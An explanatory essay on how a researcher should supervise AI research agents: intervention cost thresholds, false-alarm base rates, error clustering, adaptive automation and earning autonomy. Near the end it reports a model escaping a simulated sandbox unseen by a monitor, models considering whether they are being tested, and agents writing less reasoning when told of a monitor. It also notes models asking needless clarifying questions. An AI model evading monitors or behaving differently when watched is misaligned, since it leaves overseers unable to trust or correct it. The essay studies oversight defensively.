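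Better automatic checks may weaken an organisation's incentive to have reviewers practise finding errors. Gan and Gan model an organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the cost of errors. In one illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures come from assumptions, not measurements, but the reasoning is sound. Paying to maintain reviewers' skill is harder to justify when that skill adds little while the checker works.

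Promising to retrain people after a failure doesn't solve this, because training takes time. Suppose a team needs skill level K, keeps a share q of its skill each month, and new training takes L months to have an effect. To stay above K until then, the team must start with at least:

K / q^(L − 1)

If the team keeps 90% of its skill each month and training takes four months, the team needs about 1.37 times the minimum skill (1 / 0.9³) on the day the checker fails.

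### A review routine for the invented project

The researcher can fit most of these remedies into the hours already planned for checkpoints. A colleague from outside the project spends about an hour planting the errors.

| When | What the researcher does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Days 2–4 | Labels 50 answers without seeing the builder's labels | 35 minutes |
| Days 2–4 | Reviews 200 labelled answers, 20 of which the colleague has mislabelled | 2 hours 15 minutes |
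| Days 2–4 | Reads the 200 lies told under pressure | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Days 2–4 | Runs the overlap test on a copy with ten reworded training answers, and checks the result | 55 minutes |
| Day 8 | Calculates the detector's success rate for each source of answers before opening the analyst's figures | 45 minutes |
| Days 9–10 | Lists what must be true for the detector to pass, then reads the report and looks for evidence in the files | 4 hours |

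The times allow about 40 seconds per answer. The researcher reads in half-hour blocks, with a different task between them, because Mackworth's participants began to miss more signals within half an hour.

Suppose the researcher finds 12 of the 20 planted mistakes and six real ones among the other 180 answers. The detection probability is then about 60%, so the 180 answers probably contain about ten real mistakes, or 5.6%. If mistakes are equally common among all the answers labelled deceptive, even a perfect detector would flag only 94.4% of them and fail the committee's test. The builder would have to correct the labels before the runner starts.

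If the researcher finds five or fewer of the 20 planted mistakes, their true detection rate is unlikely to be as high as 50%, because a reviewer with that rate would find so few only about 2% of the time. Someone else should then review the labels. Whatever the result, the colleague shows the researcher which mistakes they missed and deletes the altered copy.

Ten days is too short for the researcher to lose much skill, so practice should happen between projects. Every few months, the researcher could build a small test of a detector without help from agents, doing every step from writing the definition of a lie to calculating the result, and record that they did it.

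## Deciding when to step in during a run

Signs of trouble can appear between checkpoints. Suppose that on day six of the invented project, an automatic test flags the detector's latest scores as unusual. The runner may have loaded the wrong file, or this batch may contain harder lies. The next checkpoint is 30 hours away. The researcher sees the alert at once but won't have time to open the files for ten hours.

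The researcher could wait for the checkpoint, or check the files in ten hours while the runner keeps working. They could also pause the runner until the check, or stop it and do the remaining tests by hand.

### What each choice costs

The best choice depends mainly on q, the chance that something is wrong. Let L be the loss if a fault stands until the checkpoint, and let m be the part of that loss that builds up before anyone can look. A check costs c and finds a fault with probability p. Pausing the agent costs w in idle time, and doing the work by hand costs h. The expected costs are:

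- Wait: q L
- Check: c + q (p m + (1 − p) L)
- Pause, then check: c + w + q (1 − p)(L − m)
- Take over: w + h

If the runner keeps working, a check that finds the fault comes too late to prevent the loss m. Pausing the runner prevents that loss, but if the check misses the fault, the runner resumes and the rest of the loss follows. The last formula assumes that the researcher makes no mistakes.

Suppose a fault costs $160 an hour because the analyst is already using the runner's results. Then L is $4,800 and m is $1,600. A check costs $50 and finds half of all faults. Ten idle hours cost $220, and the tests would take the researcher eight hours at $100 an hour. All of these figures are guesses.

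| Chance of a fault | Wait | Check | Pause, then check | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $48 | $82 | $286 | $1,020 |
| 10% | $480 | $370 | $430 | $1,020 |
| 30% | $1,440 | $1,010 | $750 | $1,020 |
| 60% | $2,880 | $1,970 | $1,230 | $1,020 |

Each row has a different best choice. Checking is better than waiting when q is above c / (p(L − m)), which is about 3% here. Pausing is better than checking when qm is greater than w, which here means q above about 14%. A researcher can apply this rule without knowing p, which measures how good the check is. Taking over is best when q is above about 47%.

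Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, order a test first or do nothing. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests only in between, where the result can change the decision.

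The thresholds fall as the possible loss grows. If a missed fault would cost another $100,000 after the check, the researcher should look even when the chance of a fault is only 0.1%.

The comparison assumes that checking or pausing does no harm to a run that was going well, but an intervention can make such a run fail.

### Acting before a run has settled

Robot swarms are large groups of simple robots that coordinate with their neighbours. Researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while after giving it a command. An unattended swarm's performance may improve at first, whereas neglect time, the figure used to work out how many robots one person can manage, assumes that it gets worse.

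In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people steer 40 simulated robots in search of coloured targets. When the operator sent a new heading, each robot misread it by a random angle. Every two seconds, each robot then averaged its heading with its neighbours', so connected robots gradually aligned. A new command restarted this process with fresh errors. Operators who sent commands in quick succession had more control from moment to moment, but their swarms were less cohesive.

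In one condition, commands took ten seconds to arrive and the operator's picture of the swarm was ten seconds old. People then sent an average of 17.8 heading commands, compared with 27.8 without the delay, and this waiting kept their robots better connected (0.111 against 0.084 on a mathematical measure of connectivity). But they found fewer targets, 16.7 instead of 19.9, probably because their picture of the swarm was out of date. When the display also predicted where the robots would be, people still sent few commands and found 18.9 targets, not significantly different from the result without a delay.

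Under some conditions, the best waiting time can be calculated. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that, for a class of linear systems, waiting before sending a command can improve the result, an effect called neglect benevolence. It also gave an algorithm for the best moment to send the command. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found in an experiment that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that a display showing how closely the robots agree can help.

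A supervisor also has to decide how strongly to intervene. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated an operator who tries to draw robots towards a good site without knowing that traps surround it. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots when the operator had little influence, and at least 80% when the operator had more. A supervisor who isn't sure what is wrong could ask an agent to look into a result rather than order it to change the method, so that the agent can still report that the result is correct.

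Agents that share files may also need time to adjust after a change. Suppose the researcher changes the format for storing results, and the runner adopts it at once while the analyst is still working through files in the old format. If the researcher changes the format again an hour later, three formats are in use and a strange number may come from any of them. This differs from over-correcting noise because the intervention itself creates the disturbance. But waiting helps only when something in the system is correcting the problem, so it won't help if the runner has loaded the wrong dataset.

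### When accurate warnings made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested early intervention on AI agents in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model, the critic, to watch the agents and predict failure. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

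On a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, one agent answered 64% correctly when left alone and 38% when the system undid its actions. Two other agents did about the same or slightly worse. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on course for a correct answer. Undoing the first step often made the agent abandon that answer and try another approach, which triggered more interventions.

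An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or ruin one that would have succeeded. It raises the success rate only if:

failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

The recovery rate is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate is the share of successful runs that it ruins. In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, one agent failed about 89% of the time. Intervening rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes. At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. This agent did, so intervention was expected to help, and in the full test its success rate rose by up to 2.8 percentage points. With the same recovery and disruption rates, intervention would have made an agent that succeeded half the time do much worse.

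Better predictions of which runs would fail would have helped only a little. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8 points on the question-answering tasks, while letting the agent finish two runs and always choosing the better one would have added 7 to 11. For a short task, a supervisor with doubts could therefore let the agent continue and start a second run, as long as someone can tell which result is better.

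These agents had at most 15 actions per task, and the standard warning did not explain what was wrong. A researcher who can point to the wrong file might disrupt the agent much less. But more detail doesn't always help, and the most fragile agent fell from 37% to 25% when the warning included an explanation written by the agent's own model.

AI monitors may be especially likely to step in early. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and language models decided when to help a student with brain teasers. On average, the models stepped in 24% of the way through and people 74% of the way through. The models also stepped in more often. People may have waited too long in some cases, but a supervisor should measure how many sound runs an AI monitor spoils before letting it interrupt a research agent.

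### What an alarm means when faults are rare

An alarm can catch most faults and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose 1% of an agent's steps are faulty, and an alarm goes off for 90% of the faulty steps and 5% of the sound ones. Over 10,000 steps, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound steps | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

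Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. The false alarms outnumber the real ones because there are 99 sound steps for every faulty one. The share of all steps that are faulty is called the base rate, and people often overlook it when they judge what an alarm means.

For the flagged scores on day six, a 15% chance of a fault makes pausing narrowly the best choice. Pausing has an expected cost of $516, compared with $542 for checking while the runner works. If no alarm had gone off, the chance of a fault would be about 0.1%, and the researcher should wait.

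At 200 steps a day, one agent would set off about 12 alarms, of which fewer than two would be real. Investigating each for half an hour would take six hours, three times what the researcher has for the whole project.

When most alarms turn out to be false, people tend to respond more slowly and ignore some alarms altogether, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Some people turn the alarm off. If the researcher ignores half the alarms without knowing which ones are real, an alarm that catches 90% of faults leads to a response for only 45% of them.

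Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few faults. If the alarm went off for 1% of sound steps instead of 5%, 48% of alarms would be real. The researcher could also require two different tests to agree. If both have the original error rates and their mistakes are independent, about 77% of the alarms they agree on are real, though together they catch only 81% of faults. Agreement adds little when both tests rely on the same faulty log, because their mistakes are then not independent.

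An alarm also has to switch off when the trouble passes. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tried to time interventions with a program that estimated how frustrated a human developer would be in the agent's place. In five runs, the estimate passed its threshold and stayed above it, so the alarms went off on 39% to 83% of actions. Modgil first took this to mean that the agents never recovered from difficulty. According to a later correction, the program had no way to register a recovery. Anyone who builds an alarm should test it on runs where the agent got into trouble and solved the problem.

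People can also find it hard to agree on what the alarm should detect. Modgil had three trained annotators mark where someone should have interrupted an agent during a run of 56 actions. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action appeared on all three lists. Their agreement was barely better than chance (0.047 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). This was a single run, and the agent eventually fixed the bug, so there may have been no obvious moment to interrupt. A team reviewing a failed experiment might agree more easily.

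When several people supervise a run, "pause the runner if answers are missing or every score is identical" leaves much less room for disagreement than "stop the agent if it seems stuck." Writing such rules before the run also means nobody has to weigh the consequences in the middle of the night.

### Interrupting the supervisor

An alert interrupts the supervisor as well as the agent. Experiments on computer work have generally found that people return to their work faster and are less annoyed when they are interrupted between tasks, such as after sending a message, than in the middle of one. This is probably because they have less to keep in mind between tasks. A dashboard could therefore hold ordinary questions until the supervisor finishes reviewing a file, but it should show alerts about irreversible actions immediately.

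Many of an agent's questions don't need an answer. The models tested in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked for clarification on 82% to 93% of requests that were already clear. An agent that pauses whenever it is uncertain could therefore fill the researcher's two hours with questions it could have answered from the files.

Taking over is a bigger interruption because the researcher has to understand the work before changing it. Most research on how long this takes is about drivers taking back control from an automated car. They usually react within seconds, but this is only the first stage of a takeover and doesn't mean they are ready. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) reviews studies in which people who responded quickly controlled their steering or speed less well. How long a takeover takes depends on the traffic, the warning and what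 the driver was doing.

Someone supervising research agents usually has more time to step in than a driver does, but may first have to reconstruct several days of the agents' work. No study has measured how long that takes.

A team can measure the delay before a takeover for its own project. At a quiet moment, the researcher could try to work out which dataset the runner is using, what changed since yesterday and which jobs are still running, and then reproduce one result. The time this takes is a reasonable estimate of the delay. A 90-minute delay adds $150 to the cost of taking over, raises the threshold for doing so from 47% to 56%, and uses up most of the researcher's two hours for that day.

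The runner should stay paused while the researcher catches up, so that the files don't keep changing. The researcher's first action should also be easy to undo, such as rerunning one test in a copy of the project. Quickly deleting the latest batch, by contrast, may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

### When one error makes another more likely

The cost comparison needs an estimate of q, and a recent error is one reason to raise it. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file and then draw another wrong conclusion from the result. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats errors as a Hawkes process, which is also used to model earthquake aftershocks and in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones.

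The model has two types of error. A state error is a false belief or claim about the project, such as reporting that a file is missing when it isn't. An action error is an invalid action, such as trying to open a file at the wrong address. For each type i, the expected number of errors per unit of time at time t is:

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σⱼ Σₖ φᵢⱼ(t − tⱼₖ)

The current rate of type i errors is the baseline rate μᵢ, which applies even if nothing has gone wrong recently, plus a contribution from every past error of either type. The time of the k-th past error of type j is tⱼₖ. The function φᵢⱼ gives the amount that a past error of type j adds to the rate of type i, and this amount shrinks as the error gets older. Yan and colleagues also assume that closer checking weakens these contributions.

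For example, suppose an agent has a baseline rate of 0.05 errors an hour, and each error raises the rate by 0.10, an increase that halves every three hours. Just after an error, the rate is 0.15, three times the baseline. Three hours later it is 0.10 if there have been no new errors. The chance of at least one new error in those three hours is 31%, compared with 14% if there had been no recent errors. On average, each error leads directly to about 0.43 more.

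### Testing the model on agents' logs

Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help predict new ones, using records of coding agents working on five software projects. They fitted the model to some sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. For comparison, they fitted a model that used the project, the type of AI model and the age of the session, but ignored past errors.

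The model with error history predicted the timing of errors better by 10.0 nats, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. A nat is a unit of log likelihood, which measures how much probability a model assigned to what happened. Over 52 errors, this is roughly equivalent to assigning each one 21% more probability. Error history also improved predictions by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions on a separate set of 950 runs of office-style tasks.

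The evidence is still limited. Only 23 of the 52 errors came after another error in the same session. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they had already tried other versions of the model on the data. An earlier test on 26 sessions also favoured the model, but the 95% interval included zero. In one of the five software projects, error history made predictions slightly worse.

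Better prediction also doesn't show that one error causes the next. An agent may make several mistakes in a row because it has reached a hard part of the task. If so, correcting the first mistake won't prevent the others, though it still makes sense to look more closely when the first one appears.

### A simulated supervisor

Yan and colleagues then used the model to study when a person should take control. In their simulation, either an AI system worked alone, or a person directed the project with AI help and chose how much to check. A program learned by trial and error when to switch between the two. It had access to the history of errors, and it had to balance the project's quality against penalties for errors, human work and switching.

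The policy gave the person more time in control as errors clustered more strongly.

| Strength of clustering | Human share of time, starting with the AI in control | Human share of time, starting with the person in control |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Baseline | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| 1.5 times the baseline | 73.6% | 98.1% |

At baseline strength, switching control between the AI and the person scored better than leaving either in control throughout. A version of the program that was given the number of past errors, but not how recent they were, scored worse. The cost of human work mattered as much as clustering did. When the fixed part of that cost rose from 75% to 125% of the baseline, the human share fell from 76.0% to 13.7% in runs that began with the AI in control.

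All of these control results are synthetic. Yan and colleagues chose the costs and assumed that checking reduces follow-on errors, so the percentages are not targets for a real project. Switching in the simulation also has a random delay, which makes it unsuitable as an emergency stop. Yan and colleagues recommend using permissions and separate environments as the first protection against serious damage.

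The simulation also assumes that the supervisor sees every error as soon as it happens. A researcher who looks once a day may find an error 20 hours later. In the example where the added risk halves every three hours, that risk has by then fallen to about a hundredth of what it was, and most of the follow-on errors are already in the files, so watching the runner's next few steps would do little good. The researcher should check the work the runner did in the hours after the error, and also the work just before it, in case a difficult part of the task caused several mistakes.

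## Tightening and loosening supervision during a project

A researcher who finds an error in the runner's files should first check the work around it. The error may also be a reason to supervise the runner more closely for the rest of the project, and a long stretch of sound work may be a reason to supervise it less. Engineers have studied changes like these since the 1980s, mostly by asking when a machine should take over part of a person's job. They call this adaptive automation, meaning that the level of automation changes during the work in response to the person, the task or the system's performance.

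### What can trigger a change

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes several triggers for changing the level of automation. One is a critical event. An aircraft might switch on all its defences at the start of a particular attack manoeuvre, for example. But designers have to anticipate the event, and the trigger doesn't account for how well the person is coping. A system can instead measure the person's performance or physical signs of workload, predict overload from a model of the person, or combine these methods. A schedule also works, such as automating a task for a fixed share of the time.

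Parasuraman and colleagues tested software help triggered by poor performance in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Each participant supervised an aircraft and a ground vehicle, answered radio messages, and watched a map on which icons sometimes moved. Participants identified the aircraft's targets by hand in one condition and always had target-recognition software in another. In the adaptive condition, the software came on only if the participant had noticed too few of the icon movements. Both kinds of help reduced workload and improved detection of these movements, but adaptive help had larger effects. The experimenters used the same measure to trigger the help and to judge the result, which may have favoured the adaptive condition.

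In air traffic control, a natural trigger for adjusting automated help is the number of aircraft in the controller's sector. Hilburn and colleagues used it in a 1997 simulation that compared adaptive help with constant help and with none. Later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that adaptive help can beat both. But the controller may already be overloaded by the time the count is high. *Adaptive automation based on air traffic controller decision making* describes a system designed to act earlier, based on the quality of the controller's decisions. In an experiment with human controllers, it improved efficiency and safety compared with manual control.

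For someone supervising research agents, the events might be a new dataset or a failed test, and the measure of performance might be the share of planted errors the supervisor finds. When an air traffic controller is overloaded, a machine has to take on some of the work because the aircraft keep flying. A researcher who falls behind on reviews can pause an agent instead. This is safer than giving the agents more freedom, which would remove checks just when errors are piling up.

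### How much to automate and for how long

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) separately varied how much of a task a computer did and for how long. People controlled a changing system by hand while monitoring a second task. For 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, a computer took over part of the main task at a low, intermediate or high level of automation. Kaber and Endsley compared these nine combinations with fully manual and fully automated control.

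The level of automation mattered most for performance on the main task, which was best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels gave people better situation awareness, but this neither improved their performance nor reduced their workload. The share of time the computer helped mattered most for perceived workload and for the second task, which people monitored better when the computer helped for longer. Low-level automation was the best level and 60% was the best share of time, but low-level automation did not work best when used 60% of the time.

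A researcher who needs more time for the attacker could therefore start by letting the runner work alone for longer. A researcher who keeps losing track of the runner's work could take back some of the decisions. The analogy to Kaber and Endsley's study is loose, because their participants ran the system themselves whenever the computer wasn't helping, and a research supervisor rarely does.

### Who decides

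Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, distinguishes the level of automation from the authority to change it. The system changes the level in adaptive automation, while the person changes it in adaptable automation, for example by telling an agent to stop asking permission before running each command.

A person who changes the level of supervision themselves knows that it has changed and why. But they have to notice that a change is due, often when they are busiest, and many never do. When Clare and colleagues let operators set their own prompt interval, most stayed near the default. A tired reviewer may also draw the wrong conclusion, because someone who has begun to miss errors finds fewer of them, just as they would if the agent had improved. An automatic trigger avoids both problems if it measures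 the right thing, but it can surprise the person it is meant to help.

In safety-critical research, tightening supervision by mistake wastes some hours of an agent's time, which is much less harmful than loosening it by mistake and possibly letting an error reach the release committee. It therefore makes sense to let a program tighten supervision on its own but to require a person to loosen it. The agents should have no access to that program, though they can always ask for more supervision.

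### What a switch costs

An unexpected change in supervision can leave someone with the wrong idea of who is doing what. For example, if a program stops requiring the runner to get approval for overwriting files on day six, a researcher who still expects requests might take their absence to mean that the runner hasn't overwritten anything.

People may also miss other things when the level of supervision changes. Parasuraman and colleagues cite an experiment by Durlach in which people using a military map display detected 79% of icon changes, but only 37% when a distraction such as a closing window coincided with the change. A dashboard that rearranges itself when supervision tightens or loosens might hide an alert in the same way.

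Some switches seem easier to follow than others. In 2002, Clamann, Wright and Kaber found that people in a simplified air traffic simulation coped better when adaptive automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it planned or made decisions. Hancock also warns against turning an active controller into a passive monitor who is still held responsible for the outcome. Researchers are in this position whenever they give an agent more freedom.

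A poorly chosen threshold causes needless switches. Suppose the researcher checks 100 labels a day and finds five errors on average, varying only by chance. If supervision tightens after a day with more than five errors and loosens after a day with five or fewer, it will change about every second day even though the builder hasn't changed. If it tightens above eight errors and loosens at two or fewer, it will change about once every 12 days.

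### How people loosen supervision in practice

Most people who use agents have no written rule for changing how closely they supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a February study of Claude Code users, shows that experienced users let the agent run without manual approval more often, but also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and when the agent stops.

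Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic mentions several. The default settings at the time required approval for each action, and some people may have taken a while to change them. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Also, only people who liked the tool enough to keep using it reached 750 sessions.

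Interruptions are also a rough measure of oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in about 32% of the time to give missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study can't show how many errors people let through.

These habits probably carry over poorly to research that runs overnight. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, so most users were presumably nearby. A researcher who is away for 22 hours a day can switch off approval prompts just as easily but can't interrupt as often. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to test, and that the same shift may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

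By one measure, people supervised agents less closely on complex tasks, where they probably should have supervised them more. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. An AI model estimated both figures, and Anthropic treats them as upper limits.

The supervisor's expertise seems to matter as well as the agent's reliability. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and had an AI model rate each user's expertise in the task. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. A supervisor who can rescue a failing run has a better reason to leave an agent alone.

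### Making agents earn autonomy

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities, with contributions from more than 100people in AI companies, governments, universities and civil society across 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Under the report's approach, organisations can relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

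The report recommends that developers base these changes on data about the agent's performance instead of fixing its autonomy in advance. It also warns that an agent's behaviour can drift after approval as it accumulates memories and encounters new inputs, so monitoring has to continue and must not depend on the agent's own reports. The principle doesn't include the numerical threshold a supervisor needs to decide when there is enough evidence.

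### How many clean checks are enough

Let r be the chance that a piece of work, such as one labelled answer, contains an error. If a reviewer checks n independent pieces and always recognises an error, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. An agent with an error rate above 3/n would produce n clean checks in a row less than 5% of the time. To lower the bound to 1%, the reviewer needs about 300 clean checks.

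Real reviewers miss errors. With a detection probability of p, the bound becomes:

r ≈ 3 / (n p)

A reviewer who finds half of the errors therefore needs 600 clean checks. The table also shows how many checks the reviewer needs after finding one or two errors.

| Errors found | Checks needed if reviews find every error | If they find half | If they find 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 600 | 2,000 |
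| 1 | 475 | 950 | 3,160 |
| 2 | 630 | 1,260 | 4,200 |

This is feasible for small items, since checking 600 labelled answers at 40 seconds each takes under seven hours. But if each review of an agent's work takes half an hour, 300 checks would take 150 hours, so reviewers can't establish a 1% bound that way in a ten-day project. They could do it over a year of similar projects if someone keeps a record of the results.

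An agent can easily get a short clean record by luck. If 5% of its outputs contain an error and the reviewer finds half of the errors, the agent has a 60% chance of passing 20 checks in a row. Counting only the latest clean streak makes this worse, because even a poor agent will eventually have a good streak. The count should include every check since the last real change to the agent or its task.

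The checks also have to be independent. If the researcher picks 300 answers at random from the finished dataset, the bound is valid for that dataset even if the mistakes are bunched together. Reading ten whole batches of 30 is weaker evidence, because answers from one batch tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the batch size and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same batch. With batches of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 answers give only as much information as about 77 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 4%. Predicting an agent's future work from its past work has the same weakness, because agents' errors tend to cluster.

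### When a check stops being worth its cost

A 1% bound may be more than enough for one kind of work and far too high for another. Suppose a check costs c, and finding an error prevents a loss of L. The check saves r p L on average. After n clean checks, r p is probably below 3/n, so the next check is worth less than it costs once:

n > 3L / c

This takes about 290 clean checks with the runner's figures from the day-six alert, a $50 check and a $4,800 loss. If the loss is $100,000, it takes 6,000. No realistic record of clean checks would justify letting an agent delete the only copy of the raw answers.

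This rule does not include the probability that a check detects an error. A check that has found nothing in 300 attempts may not be worth repeating, either because the work is sound or because the reviewer can't recognise what is wrong with it. To tell which, the project can plant errors in the work. If the reviewer finds most of them, supervision can loosen; otherwise, the project needs a different check.

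Some checking has to continue after supervision loosens so that someone notices if the agent gets worse. Suppose its error rate rises to 5% and the reviewer finds half of the errors in the items checked. The reviewer would find the first error after about 40 items on average when checking every item, but after about 400 when checking one in ten. The supervisor should base the lower rate on how much faulty work the project could tolerate before the reviewer finds an error.

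### When a record no longer applies

A track record covers a particular agent doing a particular kind of work. When a company replaces the model, both the error rate and the chance of catching an error may change. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in new models, some faster than they had expected.

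One of the institute's tests involved escaping from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor saw only the agent's actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. The institute used a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so the 45% figure isn't an estimate of how often it would escape in use. But a supervisor who had measured the monitor's detection rate on an older model would have greatly overestimated it for this one.

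A record on easier tasks can also be useless for judging harder ones. OpenAI's agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves a finished model, so a long record of monitoring would have been a poor guide to how well they would write that code. Combining easy and hard tasks in one record hides this difference. If an agent passes 280 easy checks and 20 hard ones, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1% overall but about 15% on hard tasks.

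Unobserved work is the hardest case, because an agent may behave differently when it suspects a test. AISI's blog post on the same research, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, appeared on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure of whether it does. Anthropic examined models' internal activity during audits, and an AI judge looked for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.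 Until someone measures that, good behaviour in obvious tests is weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary work.

Telling agents about a monitor can also reduce the evidence available to reviewers. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when OpenAI told them a monitor was watching.

A supervisor can partly solve this by waiting until the agent has finished and then choosing at random what to check. The agent then can't save its best work for the pieces someone will read, so the unread pieces should be about as good as the sampled ones. The supervisor can also compare these checks with announced ones. If 300 announced checks find three errors and 300 unannounced checks find 12, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. Random selection doesn't help with errors the agent has hidden too well for the reviewer to find.

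### Rules for the invented project

The researcher writes the rules on the first day, before any agent has a good or bad record that could influence them. The program that applies some of the rules runs on an account the agents can't access.

| What happens | What changes | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic test fails, answers are missing, or every score is identical | The agent pauses until the researcher's next two hours | The program |
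| Someone replaces an agent's model or changes its tools, instructions or dataset | The agent returns to its starting level of supervision, and its count of clean checks returns to zero | The program |
| The researcher misses a daily session | Agents whose work feeds into another agent's work pause | The program |
| The researcher finds an error that could change the release decision | The researcher checks the work before and after it, and the agent returns to its starting level with a count of zero | The researcher |
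| The researcher finds fewer than half of the planted errors | Nobody loosens supervision, and someone else reviews that kind of work | The colleague who planted them |
| An agent passes 300/p random checks of one kind | Checks of that kind fall to one item in ten | The researcher, in writing |
| An agent has any record, however long | The fixed checkpoints, the rule on irreversible steps and the limits on deleting data stay the same | Nobody |

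Under these rules, the builder never earns looser supervision. In the label review, the researcher found enough mistakes to change the release decision. After the builder corrects the labels, the researcher checks another 180 randomly chosen answers, which takes two of the three reserve hours left after watching the first day's work. If all 180 are clean, the upper bound on the share of mislabelled answers is about 2.8%, assuming the researcher has a 60% chance of catching each mistake, as estimated from the planted mistakes. That is low enough for a very good detector to pass the committee's test. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 500 clean answers and about five and a half hours.

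The runner has a better chance of qualifying for looser supervision because a program can check its scores. On day seven, a separate script recalculates 300 randomly chosen scores, and all of them match. The script catches practically every wrong score, so p is close to 1 and the bound is about 1%. The researcher cuts the human checks of the scores, leaves the script running, and uses the half hour intended for the runner to check the attacker instead. This change applies only to calculating scores. If the runner starts choosing which answers to test, the count of checked results for that work starts at zero.

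The attacker can't build up a record like this, since it may try only a few dozen methods and no two are alike. The researcher can still leave it alone between reviews from the first day, because a failed idea wastes some computing time and affects nobody else's work. When the attacker reports a lie that the detector missed, someone reads that lie before it goes into the results.
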